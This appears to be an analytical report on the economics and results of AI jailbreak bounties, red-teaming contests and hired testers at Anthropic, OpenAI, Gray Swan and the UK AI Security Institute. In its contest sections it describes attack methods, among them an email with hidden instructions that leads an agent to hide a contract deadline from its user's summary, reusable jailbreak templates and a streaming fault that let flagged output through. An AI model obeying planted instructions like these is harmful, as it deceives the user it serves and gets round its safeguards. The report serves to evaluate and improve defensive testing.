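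- A, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw first
- R, the chance that a researcher finds it first
- e, how hard each researcher searches
- β (beta), the cost of checking the reports that one unit of searching produces

In the main example, stricter rules raise the cost of taking part by about a third, and the number of researchers falls from 25.8 to 8.8. Those who remain search about 17% harder because they have fewer rivals, but total searching still falls by about 60%. Whether the vendor gains depends on β. The figures below are in the model's own units.

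| Checking burden (β) | Vendor's cost, looser rules | Vendor's cost, stricter rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.6 | 18.65 | 16.48 | −2.17 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

When checking is free, stricter rules cost the vendor more than they save. Based on the published figures, its bounty payments fall from about 4.5 to 2.1, but the expected damage from attackers rises from about 8.6 to 12.2. As checking gets more expensive, the vendor saves more by receiving fewer reports, and the stricter and looser rules cost it the same when β is about 0.211. At that point, checking makes up about 13% of the vendor's total cost under the looser rules.

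The threshold rises with the amount a successful attack costs the vendor, from 0.118 at a cost of 10 to 0.211 at 30 and 0.849 at 100. At 100, the stricter rules drive every researcher away, so the vendor gains only because checking reports had come to cost more than having no bounty at all.

A platform may not notice that its product is getting less safe, because success rates per researcher improve. Each remaining researcher's chance of being first to find a flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

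#### A vendor that keeps adjusting its bounty

These results assume that the vendor keeps its bounty the same when the rules change. If it chooses the best bounty each time, stricter rules never help it in the main example. A vendor that wants fewer reports can offer less money, so it gains nothing from a rule that also makes every researcher more expensive to attract. With β at 0.2, the vendor raises its bounty from 17.3 to 19.7 under the stricter rules but still attracts 6.3 researchers instead of 15.0, and its cost rises from 14.56 to 14.99.

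A vendor can't reduce the number of reports by cutting the reward if taking part is so easy that researchers join even without a bounty. Stricter rules can help in these exceptional cases. curl seems to have been in this position since March 2026, because it pays nothing and still gets more than one report a day.

#### Assumptions that carry the result

Oyama and colleagues assume that the number of reports rises with the effort of skilled researchers and that every report costs the same to check. They acknowledge that their model contains no low-quality reports. This is its most important omission, because it leaves out the main benefit of rules against such reports. A rule that stopped only low-quality reports would save money without losing any real flaws. The model is therefore better evidence that entry rules have a hidden drawback than that they do more harm than good.

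The result also depends on both sides searching for the same flaws. If attackers mostly look for different ones, as RAND's low rediscovery rates suggest, losing researchers matters less. The numbers are also illustrative, and attackers win most of the races in the main example. When Oyama and colleagues changed the attackers' gain so that attackers won between 5% and 50% of races, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. A threshold existed in all 14 sets of numbers in their main robustness test, but its position can't be used to predict where the threshold would be for a real company.

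A vendor can use its own records to test whether a new rule helped. It multiplies the loss from one attack by the drop in the number of valid severe reports. If the rule saved more than that, it certainly helped. For example, if an attack would cost $1 million and the vendor now gets two fewer valid severe reports a year, the rule would have to save over $2 million a year. A rule that fails the test may still have helped, because attackers won't find every flaw that researchers miss.

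### Companies search their own code

The AI tools that produce slop also find real flaws, and companies use them before outsiders can. Keverenge reports that one of Google's AI agents has found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws in the company's own web apps. These flaws let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. According to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 update and 966 in September's. The article links the rise to Microsoft's use of Anthropic's Mythos model, which began around April. The timing is consistent with this, but monthly totals don't show who found each flaw or how serious it was.

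A company's own AI reports need checking too. Stenberg, in a post quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, describes a Mythos scan of curl that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, his team concluded that only one was real. Fixing flaws is another bottleneck. TechRadar describes a test by 1Password researchers in which about half of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw.

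Companies' internal searches for flaws should make bounties less valuable by removing the easier flaws first, but bounties are still expensive. SecurityWeek reports that Google expected some individual rewards to fall in 2026, but expected to pay more in total than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

### What this implies for jailbreak reports

Judging from ordinary software, jailbreak bounties could also be flooded with AI-written reports, but the hardest part of checking them would be different. A developer can automatically run a reported prompt on its own model, so it can easily reject prompts that don't get past the safeguards. Deciding whether the answer is dangerous is harder, and in biology it takes a specialist.

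Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports, running each prompt costs $1, and an expert charges $400 to assess an answer. If 100 of the prompts work and the expert assesses only those answers, the developer spends $41,000, compared with $400,000 if the expert read everything. But AI tools can also produce jailbreaks that work, as FAR.AI's automated search did. If 500 of the prompts worked, the developer would spend $201,000, and many of the reports might describe the same weakness. Developers should probably worry more about receiving many working but repetitive jailbreaks than about reports whose prompts don't work.

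Requiring proof is also more awkward for biological jailbreaks, because the proof is the dangerous answer itself. A strict rule could push testers to produce and send more harmful material than they need to. Fixed test questions limit this, because testers don't have to look for the most alarming answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict their biology bounties to approved testers. This is stricter than most of the rules in the table and should keep out nearly all slop. In the model of Oyama and colleagues, strict entry rules do the most harm to vendors that would lose the most from an attack, which is a reason for these two companies to admit more people. But having experts check reports is expensive, which is a reason to admit fewer. Which reason matters more depends on how many capable testers the application process rejects or deters, and neither company has published that number.

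## What have jailbreak bounties and contests found?

Contests have produced tens of thousands of successful attacks on AI agents, while bounties for universal jailbreaks have produced only a handful. Anthropic has published results for six tests of its classifiers. Outsiders found six universal jailbreaks in three of the tests and none in the other three. The effect of the prize money is harder to determine, because no programme has compared paid testers with similar unpaid ones.

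| Programme | People | Effort | Prize money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first bounty, 2024 | 183 active | About 4,720 hours | $95,000 paid | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours | $55,000 paid | One universal jailbreak |
| Gray Swan's agent contest, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 pool | Over 62,000 successful attacks |
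| Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, late 2025 | 464 | About 272,000 attempts | $40,000 pool | 8,648 successful attacks |
| Anthropic's test of its newest classifiers, January 2026 | Not given | About 1,740 hours | Up to $35,000 per jailbreak | One serious flaw, no universal jailbreak |

### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic received 800 applications for its 2024 bounty, used one of its own models to grade most applicants on effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The company usually says that testers spent 3,000 hours, which is the cautious end of its estimate. Its central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, but it warns that this estimate may be too high because it relies partly on testers' reports of their own hours.

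The testers sent in 113 reports, and Anthropic analysed 85 of them. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. By that standard, nine reports had successful answers to more than six of the ten questions, but none had successful answers to all ten. When Anthropic required as much detail as the model without safeguards would give, no report had successful answers to more than five questions, and the best tester reached only six by combining several reports.

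Testers could earn money without finding a universal jailbreak, because the reward rose with the number of questions answered. Rewards averaged about $20 per hour of testing, excluding almost $3,000 that Anthropic paid people for filling in surveys, but many testers probably earned nothing.

Many of the highest-scoring reports succeeded more by exploiting the grading than by defeating the safeguards. The answers contained enough of the expected terms to score well, but Anthropic judged that they would have been much less useful to someone making a weapon. One report seemed to be a universal jailbreak until staff traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged it. An attacker could have used that fault as effectively as a weakness in the classifier, so the bounty was useful even though nobody won the top prize.

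The main limitation of this result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any company to sell it as a chatbot. The bounty showed that very strict classifiers are hard to get past, but not that a usable product would also be hard to get past.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The company seems to have used its improved classifiers, which in separate tests had raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points.

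According to Anthropic, nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One had a universal jailbreak. Another had a method that Anthropic called borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and for parts of the answer to the last question. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid $55,000 so that all four got something.

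The 339 participants may not include everyone who tried. Anthropic's chart shows the same number of people passing the first level, which suggests that the count leaves out those who didn't pass it.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. The company also left its classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who kept setting them off and fix the weaknesses they found.

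The public challenge was open to everyone, but it also had a less restrictive system, fewer questions and a narrower subject than the 2024 bounty. Any of these differences could explain why it produced a winner. The two events are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a "bug bounty program" that found one universal jailbreak, which appears to mean the public challenge.

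### Anthropic's newer classifiers

In May 2025 Anthropic closed another short bounty and moved its participants to an invitation-only programme on Claude Opus 4, as Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* relates. The paper it published in January 2026 gives results for four versions of its classifiers:

- The "last generation" system checks the user's input and the model's output separately.
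- The exchange classifier reads the output together with the input, which makes disguised answers easier to spot.
- The two-stage system screens everything with a cheap classifier and sends suspicious exchanges to a better one.
- The production system replaces the cheap classifier with a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and uses the probe's score in the final decision too.

Anthropic counts a flaw as high-risk if one method gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The last column counts methods that worked on all eight.

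| System | Queries | High-risk flaws | High-risk flaws per million queries | Worked on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

People usually cite the test of the production system, and describe it as 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. The testers were bounty participants, and HackerOne helped to run the programme. Anthropic doesn't say how many people took part. It chose the questions, designed the marking and estimated the hours from its own logs, so this wasn't an independent evaluation. Anthropic also thanks the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but doesn't report their results.

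Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak in the production system depends on the definition of "universal". For its headline result, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got answers to all eight questions, but a footnote in the same paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of questions in a field. The one high-risk flaw worked on six or seven of the eight, so it could count as universal under the footnote's definition.

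The production system was also tested the least, so its low numbers are weaker evidence than they look. If flaws turn up at a constant rate per query, a system exactly as weak as the last generation would still have produced at most one high-risk flaw in 198,000 queries about 12% of the time. It would have produced no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions about 32% of the time. The evidence that the production system is better than the last generation is therefore fairly good but not conclusive. The evidence that it is better than the two-stage system is very weak, because a system no better than that one would do as well about half the time.

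Anthropic also changed the rules between tests. For the two-stage and production systems, it gave testers practice questions with the marking scheme, replaced four of the eight questions, and moved reward money from partial successes to universal ones. The practice material should have made flaws easier to find, but the new rewards may have discouraged some testers from reporting partial successes, which would make the later systems look stronger than they are.

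The two-stage system best illustrates what a bounty can miss. Participants sent it 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the bounty found some, though Anthropic says this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Contests against AI agents

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs public contests on its own platform. Similar contests came earlier, including the Generative Red Team challenges at the hacker conference DEF CON. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan invited people to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored the contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, that over 62,000 of the attempts succeeded, and that participants caused every kind of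 violation on every model.

The contest covered jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for instructions hidden in material the agent read. An automated judge scored most attempts, and people at the British and American AI institutes handled appeals.

The $171,800 prize pool works out to less than $3 per successful attack, compared with the roughly $17,000 that Google paid for each extra valuable bug. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is per attack and the other is per bug. Gray Swan gave prizes partly for the total number of successes, which encouraged people to reuse methods that worked. One reusable template got one Google model to break the rules in 58% of the tested scenarios, and another in 50%. The 62,000 successes may therefore come from far fewer weaknesses, and fixing one could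 stop thousands of the attacks.

The follow-up contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), was harder in one respect. An attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep the agent from revealing it in its final message. In one scenario, an email contained hidden instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the agent's summary. The user would see a normal summary and miss the deadline.

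The 464 participants made 8,648 successful attacks. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, which should have kept them from focusing on well-known models. Most models ran with reasoning turned off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with it on, so the ranking isn't a perfectly even comparison. Several of the paper's authors work for companies whose models were in the contest.

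The number of successes rose almost in a straight line with the number of attempts. The line would have flattened if participants had been running out of attacks. A larger prize pool that attracted more attempts might therefore have produced proportionally more successes. But it might not have revealed many new weaknesses, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so a reworded attack counted again. They also found strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios.

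These rates are higher than a real attacker should expect, because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly what action they had to cause, while a real attacker would often have to guess. The contests are valuable mostly for their data. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and the British and American institutes the full set.

Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for prompt injections that work on agents in the software that customers use. The bounty should give a better idea of real attacks than simulated jobs do.

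### Bias bounties

Companies and non-profits have also offered prizes for evidence that AI systems treat groups of people unfairly. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) lists five such programmes, found in a search in November 2024. All were time-limited contests run by American organisations, and the published prize pools ranged from $7,000 to $24,000. Twitter held the first in 2021, giving people one week to find harms in its tool for cropping images, and received reports about many kinds of bias besides race and gender. The tool was a safe choice because Twitter had already published an analysis of its bias and partly withdrawn the tool. The scoring gave more points for harms that affected more people, and the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, objected that this discouraged participants from looking for harms to small groups. Any jailbreak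 bounty that pays by breadth gives testers a similar reason to neglect narrow but serious flaws.

### How many rewards has OpenAI paid?

The best-known figures for OpenAI come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum apparently written between April and July 2026. It states that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six vulnerabilities since July 2025, with an average payment of $250 over the previous three months. Since $250 is also the minimum payment, every reward in those months must have been $250. The maximum is $7,500.

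Six rewards is a small number compared with the older HackerOne data, in which the typical programme received four valid reports a month. But OpenAI announced its safety bounty only in March 2026, so if the earlier months were a private trial, few people could have taken part. The post gives no matching count for OpenAI's security bounty. Even with both counts, readers could infer little about which products are safer unless OpenAI also published how many people had looked and how many reports it had rejected.

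The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust, but also considers that too few people may have known about the programme, or that OpenAI may have interpreted its rules narrowly to save money. The rule that an attack must work at least half the time would also reduce the count. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons, as the post recommends.

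For the biology bounties, OpenAI gave the reward and entry rules in its July 2026 announcement, but not the number of testers, hours or jailbreaks. The GPT-5.5 round still had 18 days to run. OpenAI doubled the reward that day, but that doesn't show whether anyone had won. A company might raise a prize because nobody has claimed it, or because somebody has and the company wants more reports.

### How to read a bounty that finds nothing

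A bounty may find nothing because the safeguards are strong, or because the reward is too small, the rules cover too little or hardly anyone takes part. The headline result is the same in each case, but the detailed results can differ.

| Explanation | Other signs to look for |
|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | Skilled people spend many hours and get few partial successes, and experts outside the bounty also fail |
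| Weak incentives | People give up early or don't bother to write up partial successes |
| Narrow scope | Many attacks succeed on some questions, or in fields that the bounty excludes |
| Few entrants | Few people apply, or most of those invited never start |

In Anthropic's first bounty, 222 of the 405 people invited never became active, which suggests that the reward or the task didn't appeal to many of them. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers who look for AI flaws didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and a reward can't attract researchers who don't know the bounty exists.

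Even a large prize can be a poor incentive if few people expect to win it. The only jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier took its finder 100 hours. A tester who expected to spend that long for a 5% chance of winning $35,000 would expect to earn $17.50 an hour. Many skilled people could earn more elsewhere. Anthropic also acknowledges that it paid testers in the first bounty once an answer was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for more powerful jailbreaks.

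Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI, was disappointed that Anthropic asked only for universal jailbreaks, because a method that works on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic responds that making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%.

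That argument applies best to a novice with only one jailbreak. An expert might need help with just one step, and a patient attacker could use a different jailbreak for each question, as two winners of the public challenge did. Some questions were also much easier than others. In the first bounty, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. A bounty for universal jailbreaks is a reasonable test of whether novices can get help with a whole project, but a poor test of whether the safeguards let some harmful answers through.

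#### How much should a null result change anyone's mind?

Suppose a developer thinks its safeguards are equally likely to be weak or strong. With weak safeguards, testers would find a universal jailbreak once every 1,000 hours on average. With strong ones, it would take them 10,000 hours. These rates are invented. If testers work for h hours and find nothing, the chance that the safeguards are weak becomes

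e^(−h/1,000) ÷ [e^(−h/1,000) + e^(−h/10,000)]

Each exponential is the chance of finding nothing in h hours at that rate.

| Hours of testing with no find | Chance that the safeguards are weak | Expected universal jailbreaks per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 48% | 5.3 |
| 434 | 40% | 4.6 |
| 1,736 | 17% | 2.6 |
| 4,720 | 1% | 1.1 |

A hundred hours of failed attempts should hardly change the developer's view. The 1,736 hours spent testing Anthropic's production system would cut the estimated flaw rate by about half, and the 4,720 hours of the first bounty would cut it by about four-fifths. A common statistical rule, which assumes nothing about weak and strong safeguards, gives an upper limit on the rate by dividing three by the number of hours. For 1,736 hours, the limit is about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, with 95% confidence.

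The calculation assumes that every hour is equally productive, that finds are independent, and that testers report everything they find and are as good as the attackers the developer is worried about. If just a quarter of the 1,736 hours (434) were useful, the chance of weak safeguards would fall only from 50% to 40%.

Equal productivity is probably the least realistic assumption. Participants in the first bounty spent an average of about 26 hours each, and those in the public challenge about 11. If a good jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of learning how the system behaves, a thousand people who each try for an hour may all fail. Skill matters just as much. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, so a developer may learn more from a few hours of work by the best testers than from hundreds of hours by beginners.

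A developer can make a null result more informative by publishing how many hours each tester spent and how close they came to succeeding. It could also plant a known flaw in a copy of the system and see whether participants find it. If they miss it, their failure to find other flaws is weak evidence that none exist.

### What would people have found without payment?

A developer can't tell what a bounty achieves without knowing which flaws people would have reported anyway. None of these programmes was designed to find that out. Their organisers report what paid participants found, but there was no similar unpaid group working on the same system for comparison.

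Anthropic's public challenge comes closest to testing whether prizes make people try harder, though it was not designed to. It began on 3 February without a prize, and Anthropic announced prizes two days later. All four winners finished on the sixth or seventh day, after the announcement. This is what one would expect if the money made people try harder, but also if the task took most of a week or if news of the challenge reached better jailbreakers late. Participants also worked through the levels in order, so some winners may have made much of their progress before they heard about the prizes.

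People find some flaws without being paid. Twitter users noticed apparent racial bias in the cropping tool in 2020, a year before the company offered prizes, and the Algorithmic Justice League criticised Twitter for not rewarding them. Since May 2025 Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on social media and other public sites. But comparing the number of these reports with the number from the bounty wouldn't isolate the effect of money, because bounty testers also get free access, a fixed set of questions and permission to attack the system.

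A developer could separate these effects by randomly dividing accepted applicants into two groups. Both would get the same model, questions, access and legal permission, but the developer would pay only one. Suppose the paid group found six universal jailbreaks at $35,000 each and the unpaid group found four. The bounty would have cost $210,000 for two extra jailbreaks, or $105,000 per extra jailbreak.

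Even this experiment would need many participants. With so few universal jailbreaks, a gap of six to four between the groups could easily be chance, so the developer would have to repeat the test over several rounds or also count partial successes. The developer would also have to keep the groups from talking to each other, since unpaid testers might stop trying if they learned that others were earning $35,000 for the same work.

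## How do hired red teams compare with bounties?

Paying testers for their time should be the cheaper way to look for flaws that are very hard to find. A bounty should work better when success is fairly likely or the developer can't tell who is skilled. Test results published in 2026 are consistent with this but don't prove it. Government experts developed a broad jailbreak of Claude Fable 5's safeguards within hours, while about 1,000 hours of public bounty hunting on a similar system produced only two narrow ones. But the experts also had more experience and worked under different conditions, so the difference in results is weak evidence about how best to pay testers.

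### Who pays when a tester finds nothing?

A developer pays a hired red team even if it finds nothing, whereas it pays bounty testers only if they succeed. In return for taking on that risk, the developer chooses the red team's testers, their access and the part of the system they attack.

Suppose a tester could earn $10,000 elsewhere in the 100 hours it takes to look for a universal jailbreak (these numbers are invented). A contract costs the developer $10,000 whether or not the tester finds one. If the tester has a 20% chance of success, a $50,000 bounty also pays $10,000 on average, so a tester who didn't mind risk would accept either.

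Most people do mind risk. Economists often model this by assuming that each doubling of a person's savings is worth the same to them, so going from $50,000 to $100,000 matters as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. The smallest bounty the tester would accept is then

B = S × [(1 + W/S)^(1/p) − 1]

S is the tester's savings, W is the pay they give up, and p is their chance of success. The table shows the results for a tester with $50,000 in savings.

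| Chance of success | Bounty needed if the tester doesn't mind risk | Bounty needed if the tester does | Developer's average cost with the larger bounty | Share of contract hours that must be useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20,000 | $22,000 | $11,000 | 91% |
| 20% | $50,000 | $74,400 | $14,900 | 67% |
| 5% | $200,000 | $1.87m | $93,300 | 11% |

The last column allows for the main drawback of a contract, that a hired tester may slack off or lack skill. If half the hours are wasted, the developer has to buy 200 hours, for $20,000, to get the same search. The bounty is then cheaper when the chance of success is 20%, but the contract is still far cheaper when the chance is 5%.

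On these numbers, OpenAI's $50,000 biology reward would attract the tester only if they thought their chance of winning it was at least 26%. A richer tester would accept a lower chance. One with $500,000 in savings would search for a 5% chance of winning $243,000, which would cost the developer about $12,100 on average. A testing company can also spread its risk over many searches, so it may accept terms that would deter a freelancer.

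Bounties also let testers select themselves, an advantage the table leaves out. Testers often know their own skill better than the developer does, and those who expect to fail tend to stay away. A developer that hires testers has to choose them itself.

Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a private competition that offered rewards for jailbreaking Fable 5. Anthropic reports in the model's system card, a document about its tests and risks, that none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded. Anthropic then switched the competition to hourly pay because the task was so difficult and it wanted to keep participants engaged. This fits the example's prediction for a hard target, although one company's decision is only mild support.

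### What else can a contract provide?

Hired and government testers often get access that an open bounty seldom offers. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, a near-final version of GPT-5.5 before release, along with a version that refused fewer cyber requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), CAISI's experts switched to the second version when the first refused to help. They could therefore judge what help a jailbroken model would give without having to find a jailbreak. A developer would be reckless to give such a model to anyone who signed up for a bounty.

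Hired testers can also work with the developer's engineers on fixes, whereas a bounty hunter usually sends a report and waits for a decision. The people who devised an attack are well placed to tell whether a patch blocks the technique or only the example they sent. Davies says his team at the institute has helped both OpenAI and Anthropic fix the vulnerabilities it found.

Developers can pay contractors to measure a model's abilities as well as to find flaws. Irregular, which tests AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks, found that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the company's 11 long attack scenarios, while GPT-5.4 solved 5. The average success rate rose from 9% to 26%. These results help OpenAI decide how strong its safeguards need to be, but a bounty hunter couldn't claim a reward for them because they aren't flaws.

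Bounties can offer some of these benefits. Anthropic's 2024 bounty covered an unreleased safeguard system, and its private competition on Fable 5 began before launch. But the more a developer restricts entry and shares information, the more a bounty resembles a contract that pays only for success.

### What did testers find in GPT-5.5?

The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in longer sessions where the model used tools. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute to check had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't confirm that the final safeguards worked.

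This voluntary government testing differed from a commercial contract because taxpayers pay for it and the developer doesn't choose the testers. Like contractors, however, the institute's testers earn the same whether or not they find anything.

OpenAI also ran campaigns with unnamed outside red-teamers. In biology, they got past the model's training with sustained effort, but OpenAI says a separate classifier caught the relevant jailbreaks. OpenAI also reports that its final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from the biology and cyber campaigns. This shows that OpenAI acted on the testers' findings, but not how much the testers missed. OpenAI doesn't give the number of testers, hours or jailbreaks, so outsiders can't compare the campaigns with the institute's six hours.

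There is also no bounty result to compare, because OpenAI's bounty on GPT-5.5 covered biology and the institute's jailbreak was for cyberattacks. OpenAI's public safety bounty does not cover jailbreaks, which the company leaves to occasional private campaigns on particular harms, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). A member of the public who found the same cyber jailbreak that April therefore could not have claimed a reward through the public bounty.

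### What did testers find in Fable 5?

Fable 5 allows a better comparison because Anthropic had several groups attack its cyber safeguards at around the same time. Some groups attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

| Tester | How they were paid | System | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | By the government | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
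| Gray Swan public bounty | For results | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
| Gray Swan private bounty | For results, later by the hour | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Terms not given | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | Jailbreaks on several separate tasks |
| 10a Labs | Terms not given | Not specified | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
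| ALICE | Terms not given | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Terms not given | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful question answered |

The institute's jailbreak got the model to answer single questions in fields such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After two more days, the institute sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete one. It was still working on this when Anthropic released the model. In the statement it shared with Anthropic, the institute warned that these were interim results and that the time it took did not measure how robust the safeguards were. Having to adapt its methods to long tasks had slowed it down.

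Three days after the launch, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. That claim is consistent with the institute's result if a "universal" jailbreak must unlock most cyber tasks from start to finish, but it is harder to defend if the jailbreak only has to get answers to a wide range of single questions.

#### Access

The bounty hunters worked under worse conditions because they couldn't use the API to automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. Anthropic's own automated attacker could do both, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with that model's ordinary safeguards. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

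The private bounty was also small, with 2,000 submissions. Anthropic says its identity checks and the short duration limited the number. The public bounty received about 100,000 attempts in roughly 1,000 hours, or one every 36 seconds. At that rate, the private submissions would represent only about 20 hours of work, and 20 hours without a jailbreak would be weak evidence even if every participant were an expert.

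#### Skill

The institute and Anthropic's unnamed partner both attacked the final version of Fable 5's safeguards. The partner tried 30 public jailbreaks and got no answers to individual harmful questions about cyberattacks. The institute developed its own attack and got such answers within hours. Their questions may have differed, but the results suggest that the attacks testers use matter more than whether they are paid for their time.

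Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply an automated technique that the institute had published in February 2026. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. Reading about a technique evidently doesn't give testers all the skill of its inventors. The six hours spent on GPT-5.5 also don't include the institute's earlier work. By late 2025, Davies's team had spent two years attacking models from most of the leading developers.

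CNAS compares the institute's results with the January 2026 test of Anthropic's newest classifiers, in which testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours. It argues that the institute's new technique began a period in which jailbreaks are easier to find. The technique may well have helped attackers, but the change from 1,700 hours to six doesn't show how much easier jailbreaking became, because the January testers were bounty participants and attacked different safeguards from those on GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

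A developer could isolate the effect of the payment method by randomly assigning half of its testers to be paid by the hour and half for results. Anthropic's switch to hourly pay comes close to this experiment, but the testers paid by the hour may have benefited from what they learned while working for prizes.

### OpenAI's partnerships with Cathedral and Hacktron

In November 2026, OpenAI announced partnerships with two security companies, Cathedral Systems and Hacktron. The partnerships concern the security of OpenAI's products and infrastructure, so they are not contracts to find jailbreaks.

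Cathedral's experts will work with OpenAI's teams to look for weaknesses in its systems and check that fixes work. Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* reports that this work was still in preparation and that OpenAI had published no results. Hacktron will focus on the connections between OpenAI's products and other companies' services. Zhang, in *Partnering with OpenAI*, adds that Hacktron's researchers will work with OpenAI's engineers and get broader access to OpenAI's most advanced models. Zhang also praises OpenAI there, but he is Hacktron's chief executive, so his praise isn't independent.

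Hacktron had already taken part in OpenAI's security bounty. Its *About* page says it combined two flaws to get into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts in under 72 hours, and proved it with a harmless proposed change to some code. Headlines from September 2026, listed on its press page, *Medien*, put the reward at $6,500 and the number of researchers at three. That is about $2,200 each, which is modest for access to staff accounts at a leading AI company.

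OpenAI's later increase in rewards probably came too late to help Hacktron. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI promised to top up bounties awarded in the 30 days before its November announcement, but the press was already reporting Hacktron's reward in mid-September.

The partnership may be worth more to Hacktron than the bounty was, although neither company's payment terms are public. If bounty hunters hope to win contracts, their incentive to search is greater than the published reward. The developer also benefits from seeing who finds serious flaws before it hires anyone. It can direct the best people to areas that bounty hunters neglect, such as connections that are tedious to test. Hiring from a bounty program avoids much of the risk of choosing unskilled testers, but it could miss skilled people who can't afford to work for an uncertain reward first.

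### Can a developer trust testers it pays?

A developer that hires testers defines their task and often decides what the public learns. Because the testers want to be hired again, they may avoid awkward questions, describe flaws mildly or agree to test a version of the system that is easier to defend.

The usual reply is that testers get repeat business by finding flaws. A developer learns little from an expensive report that lists no flaws, and testers look bad if strangers break the model a week later. Suppose a lenient report would raise a testing company's chance of winning another $200,000 contract by 10 percentage points, which is worth $20,000 on average. If being caught would cost the company $500,000 of future work, leniency would be profitable only if the chance of discovery were below 4%.

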